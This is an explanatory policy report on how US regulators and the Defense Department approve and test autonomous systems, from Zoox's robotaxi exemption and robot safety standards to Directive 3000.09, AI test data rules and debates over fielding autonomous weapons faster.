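Zoox sought its exemption on the last ground. NHTSA (2026) exempted its robotaxi from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors and brakes, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, so its fleet, which had 105 vehicles in July 2026, could grow almost fiftyfold over the two years.

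The conditions are unusually flexible because NHTSA specifies where and how the vehicles may operate in a separate authorisation, which it can change without granting a new exemption. A company might start on slow streets in one area and add faster roads as its software improves. Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of its service areas and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. The public could comment on the original application, but the agency's description of the process does not mention comments on later authorisations.

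The finding of equal safety applies to the vehicle's equipment. Morrison said that Zoox's systems outperform those of a compliant vehicle but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving works properly. As the table shows, federal regulators supervise a vehicle's driving more closely when it has no steering wheel.

| Vehicle | Federal step before use | Federal terms on its operation |
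|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car with added driverless software | The manufacturer certifies the equipment | None |
| Research prototype that doesn't meet the standards | Special exemption | Set in NHTSA's decision letter |
| Zoox's robotaxi | Part 555 exemption | Set in an authorisation that NHTSA can change |

NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it updates its equipment standards. The operating terms attached to those exemptions would then end too, possibly before the driving standard is ready.

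### State permits and crash reports

Hawaii, California, Nevada, Arizona, Texas and Arkansas require a permit and state authorisation to test or operate automated vehicles, according to KANW's *Advocates urge New Mexico lawmakers to enact stricter regulations* (2026). New Mexico requires only compliance with traffic laws and five days' notice of testing. NHTSA wants to replace these differing state rules with a single national standard, but until one exists, a state permit may be the only official check on a car's driving before it carries passengers.

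After deployment, NHTSA depends heavily on crash reports. A 2021 standing order requires companies to report certain crashes involving driverless systems, or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed under human supervision. Before that, the agency often learned of crashes from the news. An April 2025 amendment ended the reporting requirement for types of crash that rarely led to further action.

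From June to December 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving driverless systems and 787 involving driver assistance. KANW gives a later 12-month count of 1,199 crashes involving driverless systems and 1,857 involving driver assistance. The monthly average for driverless systems rose from about 80 to 100, but without the fleets' mileage, nobody can tell whether the cars became less safe or drove more. By July 2026, NHTSA's contacts with companies since the amendment had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls.

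### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

Two voluntary standards describe the safety evidence a developer should have. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, Zoox issued a recall in July because its cars might not detect heavy smoke even with every sensor working. A developer who follows the standard looks for conditions, such as smoke, that could trigger unsafe behaviour and finds the weakness behind each one. The developer then improves the design or restricts where the car may drive, and keeps testing for dangerous conditions nobody has thought of yet until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

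UL 4600 requires an assurance case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and software updates. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each relevant one. The developer must also take measurements in service that would show if an assumption is false. If the case relies on cars always stopping for school buses, for example, the developer should count the times they don't. An independent assessor must review the case, but UL 4600 sets no driving test or acceptable crash rate.

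No federal vehicle standard requires either document. A customer or insurer can insist on them, and a company that ignored both would have a harder time defending itself after a crash.

### Limits for robots near people

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1, which ISO (2025) reissued in February 2025, covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the robot's tool and surroundings. The US counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts.

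The 2025 revision gives more detailed requirements for safety functions, adds cybersecurity, and incorporates ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with people. It treats collaboration as a feature of the application rather than the robot, because even a slow, light arm is dangerous if it holds a knife.

One method is to limit force so that the robot can touch a person without injuring them. The 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066 allowed up to 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kilograms) when a robot presses on a hand, but only 65 newtons on the face. It also limited pressure, since a sharp edge can injure with little force.

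The other method is to keep the robot far enough away that it can always stop before contact. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + d_s + C .$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $v_r$ the robot's speed towards the person, $T_r$ the reaction time, $T_s$ the stopping time, $d_s$ the robot's stopping distance and $C$ a margin for measurement errors and for a person's arm reaching past the sensor. Engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the minimum distance is about 1.1 metres. If the arm moves twice as fast and brakes at the same rate, the distance rises to 2.1 metres.

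Neither limit depends on how the robot chose its movement, so both can work with a learned controller, much like run-time assurance. The safety functions must be very reliable. ISO 10218 typically requires a level called PL d for the highest risks (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). This corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure is meant for faults in the safety system and does not include the chance that a learned camera system fails to recognise a person.

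### What OSHA can do

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety law, has no standard specifically for robots and does not approve them before use. Its general duty clause requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA's rules on machine guards and on shutting off power during maintenance also apply to robots.

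An OSHA inspector can use ISO 10218 or its US counterpart as evidence that an employer should have known about a hazard and could have reduced it. These voluntary standards therefore matter legally mostly after an inspection or accident. OSHA penalizes the employer, not the robot's maker. The law protects employees, so it generally doesn't cover unpaid students in university robotics laboratories.

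Commercial pressure can be stronger. Carole Franklin directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group. She says in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that standards are not law, but companies have to follow them if customers or regulators demand certification.

### Why a legged robot defeats the emergency stop

When someone presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, its motors lose power and its brakes hold it still. A legged robot needs power to balance, so an emergency stop that cuts power can make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

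Prather and Keller, working with a study group of the engineering society IEEE, report that the average humanoid robot is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second. To stay clear of a fall, people would have to keep more than 1.6 metres away even when the robot was standing still, which would rule out most side-by-side work.

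The robot could keep its power on long enough to crouch or sit down. But then its balance software becomes part of the safety system, and it has to work just when something else has gone wrong. A robot that throws out an arm or takes a quick step to recover its balance may also hit someone. Prather and Keller found no standard test for whether a robot can do this safely. They also doubt that failures per hour are a suitable measure, because the outcome depends on the robot's posture, the floor and what it is carrying.

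Manufacturers have found partial solutions. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that Neura Robotics designed its 176-pound humanoid to collapse onto itself if it cannot recover its balance. Dexmate puts its robots on heavy wheeled bases, and Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. The cage is the easiest of these to justify, but it keeps the robots from working where people do, which is the main attraction of a humanoid.

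Existing standards do not fill the gap. BSI, the British standards body, notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and that the standard for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover machines that need active control to stay balanced. ISO listed it in June 2026 as a committee draft under review. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish in May 2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home or shop.

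### NIST's robot tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops repeatable physical tests for robots. The best known are for robots that help emergency crews. A robot might climb stairs, cross uneven blocks, open a door or read a small chart through its camera, while testers record how often it succeeds and how long it takes. ASTM International has published more than 20 test methods for such robots, and Prather and Keller say many would also suit humanoids.

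These tests measure what a robot can do, and the buyer decides what is good enough. The tests do not certify that the robot is safe around people.

A new international standard tests how well legged robots move on stairs, slopes and obstacles, according to the Russian article *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026). The standard should make manufacturers' claims easier to compare, but a robot that does well in these tests could still fall dangerously when its power fails.

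### Fixed tests or flexible rules?

NHTSA argues that operating terms fixed for a vehicle's lifetime do not suit driverless software, which can change a great deal in a few years. Flexible terms also let manufacturers expand without a new exemption each time. Robot makers also argue against excessive caution. Brad Porter, whose company Cobot builds wheeled robots that move at walking speed, told Mint that people should keep the risks in perspective.

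Critics worry that flexible terms rely too much on a company's own claims about its safety. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small trucking businesses, wants "rigorous oversight, not assumptions or unverified assurances from industry", according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). Terms written for one company could also favour it over its rivals. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports that Zoox's exemption came with a promise of rules that would evolve with the company's technology.

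In New Mexico, safety advocates pointed out that companies can operate driverless vehicles without submitting safety data or passing a preliminary test. Daniel Cook of the Teamsters union said that a truck he drove with similar technology braked hard after reading a speed-limit sign and stopped for a median that it mistook for an obstacle. This is one driver's account of a system he was supervising, but a fixed test could easily check for unnecessary braking. State legislator Joy Garratt favoured a permit that the state could revoke. City transport officials have other priorities. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) urges NHTSA to consider cities and first responders, whose work depends on how a whole fleet behaves at an emergency scene.

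Fixed tests offer the best protection against known dangers. A school-bus test for every software release might well have caught Waymo's fault before its cars passed any children. Such tests protect much less against dangers nobody has listed. For those, a regulator needs crash reports, mileage and the power to restrict a fleet quickly. NHTSA has given itself that power over Zoox through the exemption. It could get more of the benefit of both approaches by extending similar reporting and operating terms to driverless cars that still have a steering wheel, though it might need new legal authority.

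## How does the US military decide that an autonomous system may be fielded?

The Department of Defense writes the rules for its autonomous systems and also buys, tests and uses the systems, so an independent judgement usually has to come from one of its own offices. Carmakers also certify their own vehicles, but they answer to an outside regulator. The department's rules require testing in realistic conditions, and a weapon that chooses its own targets often needs approval from senior officials as well. The rules set no acceptable failure rate, however, and the office that oversees the most realistic tests has reportedly lost most of its staff.

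### From prototype to fielding

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a marked area and attacks enemy tanks without asking a person to approve each attack. Early research, like the X-62A flights, needs no senior approval. After that, the drone goes through roughly these steps, some of which overlap:

1. Three senior officials review the design before formal development begins.
2. Developmental testers work with the engineers to find out what the drone can do and what needs fixing.
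3. Safety engineers list the hazards and rate each one by how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. A named official must accept the remaining risk, and higher risks need a more senior official.
4. Lawyers check the weapon against domestic and international law, especially the law of war.
5. Operational testers, who are independent of the developer, have ordinary soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions against a mock enemy.
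6. Three senior officials review the evidence before fielding, which means making the drone available for real operations.

An unarmed cargo helicopter skips the weapons lawyers and both senior reviews, but it still needs testing and a safety review.

### Which systems need senior approval

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not cover unarmed vehicles and aircraft, cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. Some weapons it covers are exempt from senior review.

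| Example | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed helicopter that carries cargo | No | No |
| Software that attacks computer networks | No | No |
| Drone that attacks a tank an operator has picked | Yes | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a staffed base | Yes | No |
| Jammer that disables enemy drones by itself without destroying them | Yes | No |
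| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | Yes |

The exemption for defensive guns covers only attacks on objects. A gun that chose people as targets would need the review.

A weapon's classification depends on who selects the target, so a learned taxiing network would not turn a bomber into an autonomous weapon. However, the two main definitions overlap. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets without further help from an operator, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone with software for both modes could fit either definition. The directive therefore requires senior review if any intended mode is autonomous, and forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its approved mode. But as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, only policy then keeps some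 fielded weapons semi-autonomous. The military could make such a weapon autonomous without building anything new.

### Human judgement, realistic tests and retesting

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. For the tank-hunting drone, a commander might exercise that judgment beforehand by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target. If the drone can't act as the commander intended, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for more input.

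This works much like run-time assurance, where the backup is to break off. A simple monitor can check the drone's position and the time, but it can't easily check whether the vehicle ahead is a tank or a tractor, because that check depends on the learned component the monitor is supposed to supervise.

Tests must show that the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This makes military testing harder than civil testing because an enemy can trigger a fault deliberately. A taxiing aircraft meets glare only as often as the weather produces it, but an enemy who discovers that a drone mistakes a painted sheet for a tank will put out many painted sheets. A fault that appeared once in 1,000 tests may then become common within weeks.

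The directive sets no acceptable failure rate. It requires developers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", but says they need not do so by making a weapon that never attacks. An under secretary is responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Changes made after the first operational tests need new verification and testing to show that critical safety features still work. The directive describes a weapon by its operating states, which for the drone might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. If an update adds a state, testers must examine how the drone behaves in it. If it changes how the drone moves between states, for example by letting it go straight from searching to attacking, the whole system may need another operational test.

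This approach suits ordinary software better than neural networks. Retraining can change which vehicles the drone attacks without changing the list of states. The directive requires suitable tests after any change, but the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation decides how much retesting to order.

### What the senior officials check

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the design before formal development. They check that it leaves room for human judgement, limits attacks in time and area, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a realistic test plan. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers now want results instead of plans,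 and they also check that operators have training, that someone will monitor changes in how and where the weapon is used, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not behave as intended.

A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so an urgently needed weapon must still go through verification and realistic tests.

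Outsiders have almost no evidence about how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it since it began in 2012. When the group asked in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or programmes had avoided it by keeping an operator in the targeting decision. The second explanation would count partly in the directive's favour, because the prospect of a review would have kept people involved.

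The 2023 revision added a flow chart and a working group to advise programmes, but Breaking Defense found that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

### Has a new directive replaced the 2023 text?

Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May 2026 that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", according to Military Times. He cited new technology, the threat from adversaries and lessons from fighting Iran, and expected the policy to change more often in future.

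The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, requires the 2023 directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. No updated directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

The memorandum favours speed, but it also requires testing and makes commanders accountable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Taken literally, this standard is very demanding, because testing a network reveals least about conditions nobody planned for. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, and a policy for national security systems that matches the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. The civilian rules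 exclude national security systems, and the new policy could partly fill that gap.

Senator Ruben Gallego worries that a hurried update could shorten testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks to US troops and allies. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, according to his office.

The department has also been removing limits set by its suppliers. In January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department later took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. Without such limits, safety depends more on the department's own testing and review.

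### What operational testers must do

The detailed procedures are in Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual applies to unarmed systems as well as weapons. Its most important rule concerns data, which it divides into four sets:

- Developers use training data to fit the network.
- They use validation data to compare versions and adjust settings.
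- Developers and testers share a test set, so that both measure the finished network in the same way.
- Testers keep an independent test set that developers never see. It includes familiar examples, unfamiliar ones and some with errors.

The last set has to stay secret so that developers can't use it to choose a network. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a network, each of which correctly identifies 90% of vehicles, and picks the one that scores best on a shared set of 100 images. If the versions make independent errors, the chosen one will typically score about 95% on that set by luck alone. Its expected score on images not used to choose it is still 90%.

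Testers must then examine the network inside the complete system, including the people who use it. They check whether operators can predict what the machine will do and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. They must also account for how the network changes when engineers shrink it to fit a smaller computer, and try attacks such as corrupting the training data or disguising a target. Tests of the network alone are optional, which makes sense because the same recognition error can be harmless in one system and deadly in another.

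The programme manager must give testers access to the training data and the technical details of the neural network. Testers also help shape contracts so that the government has the right to obtain the trained parameters. If a contract omits that right, testers may have to rely on the developer's own figures.

After fielding, the programme needs a plan for detecting changes in the incoming data and a list of events that would trigger more testing. Testers must support systems that can raise an alarm, disengage or return to an earlier version of the software. Under the manual, the independent test set should also grow over time to include situations that earlier tests missed.

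The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, so it leaves out many of the agents built for air combat. The directive still requires realistic tests of such agents if they control weapons, but for now testers have to work out for themselves how to run those tests.

### What the two guidebooks recommend

The Department of Defense has published two guidebooks for developmental testers. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) starts from the premise that nobody can test a learned component exhaustively, because small changes in the input can change the output, networks have too many parameters to examine, and developers often change the system before testers finish. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers whole machines that act in the physical world.

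Testers should evaluate the datasets as well as the networks trained on them. They should join a project early, while developers can still fix gaps in the data cheaply. The second guidebook warns that data may be unrealistic, insecure or too scarce.

It also finds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or impossible to test. For example, testers can't measure whether a system meets the requirement "recognise tanks reliably" unless it specifies a success rate and operating conditions, as in "recognise 95% of tanks within 2 kilometres in daylight, with less than half of each tank hidden". The recommended methods include automated searches for unusual cases and tests at the edge of the operating conditions.

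Both guidebooks include run-time assurance, and the second lists it as a test method. Testers who use a run-time monitor this way still need to record each time it intervenes.

Both also favour continuous testing, which gathers evidence from the first simulation until after fielding, rather than in a few large test events. This suits software that changes every month, but old results count for a new version only if somebody can show that they still apply.

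An assurance case can help with that, and the second guidebook recommends using them. For the tank-hunting drone, part of one might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Change that would reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks only inside the marked area | Proof and flight tests of the position monitor | A new navigation sensor |
| It tells tanks from other vehicles | Results on the independent test set and in field trials | Retraining, a new region or a new enemy decoy |
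| An operator can call off an attack | Trials with soldiers while testers jam the radio | A new radio or a stronger enemy jammer |

After retraining, the developer could keep the evidence for the first claim but would need new evidence for the second.

### Rules, advice and what programmes do

| Document | Is it binding? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Yes | Covers only weapons; the deputy secretary can waive senior review |
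| Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Yes | Leaves out reinforcement learning; the operational test office can approve exceptions for programmes it oversees |
| Guidebooks (2025) | No | Programmes may ignore them |
| Responsible AI memo (2021) | The department expects programmes to follow it | It is not a formal instruction |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at how projects treat the 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes GAO's survey of officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the memo's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

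Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know. The staffing problem is clearer, because as of February 2026 the division that helps teach these principles had filled three of its 10 posts, and GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Fewer testers and more to test

The operational test office has reportedly gone from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and from overseeing 251 programmes to 152. On those figures, each civilian now covers about five programmes, compared with two before. The 99 programmes the office no longer oversees must still test their systems, but they don't need its approval for their test plans. The office's past reports are also reportedly no longer public, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether a weapon passed its tests.

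The Defense Department has asked Congress for $55 billion in 2027 funding for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops uncrewed vehicles and autonomous weapons, according to Military Times. That is over 240 times the group's current budget of $225 million, and even a small part of the increase would pay for a great deal of testing.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to supply drones and robots to all the services. He argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The team setting it up, Project Agincourt, has to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans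 to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

It is unclear whether Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. Vincent writes that it must. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law, but the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation.

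The National Law Review expects Project Agincourt's own organisation to handle developmental testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would also give a similar command the authority to run operational tests. Each service already tests the weapons it wants through its own test agency, but a command whose purpose is to get drones to units quickly would have a strong reason to pass them. The Army has already directed its staff to field autonomous combat vehicles and weapons faster by fiscal year 2028.

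### Should the military field first and test later?

Delays in approving a defensive system can lead to deaths. Suppose two enemy drones hit a base each month and a new defensive gun would stop three-quarters of them. If approval takes six months longer than necessary, nine drones that the gun would have stopped hit the base.

Hegseth made a similar argument in a September memo on counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo says commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals. A spokesperson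 for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

Sharing reviews is sensible if the use is the same. Passing tests in an empty desert does not show that a gun can protect a base beside a busy airport. Deciding that two uses match is therefore a safety decision, even if it seems administrative.

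Supporters of faster fielding also point out that real use produces data no test range can match. In Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their tactics, drones have caused an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. That figure includes drones flown by people, and it isn't evidence that lightly tested autonomous drones are reliable. Field data also have gaps, because operators may never find out that a drone hit the wrong truck 30 kilometres behind enemy lines.

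The case for independent testing is strongest when a fault is rare and the military uses many copies of a system. Suppose an autonomous gun fires at a friendly aircraft once in 100,000 hours. Testers would have to run one gun for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without such a mistake to show that the rate was no higher. With 500 guns on constant watch, the mistake would happen about every eight days. No realistic test programme could measure that rate beforehand, but testers could look for the conditions behind the mistake, such as a friendly aircraft whose identification signal has failed, and try them in a few days.

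In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Defense Department, later found that the military had seen problems identifying friendly aircraft in many training exercises but had never properly fixed them. Directive 3000.09 exempts a supervised weapon such as a Patriot from senior review when it defends a staffed base against missiles, so preventing a similar failure would depend mainly on testers and on whether anyone had to act on their findings.

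Interim approval is a reasonable compromise for a defensive system that troops urgently need, provided it applies to one place and one mode, has an end date, and requires crews to record every mistake they notice. Independent testers would then have to study those records and check each software update against data the developer hasn't seen. Fielding systems faster therefore creates more work for the operational test office, which the reported cuts leave with about a quarter of its civilian posts.
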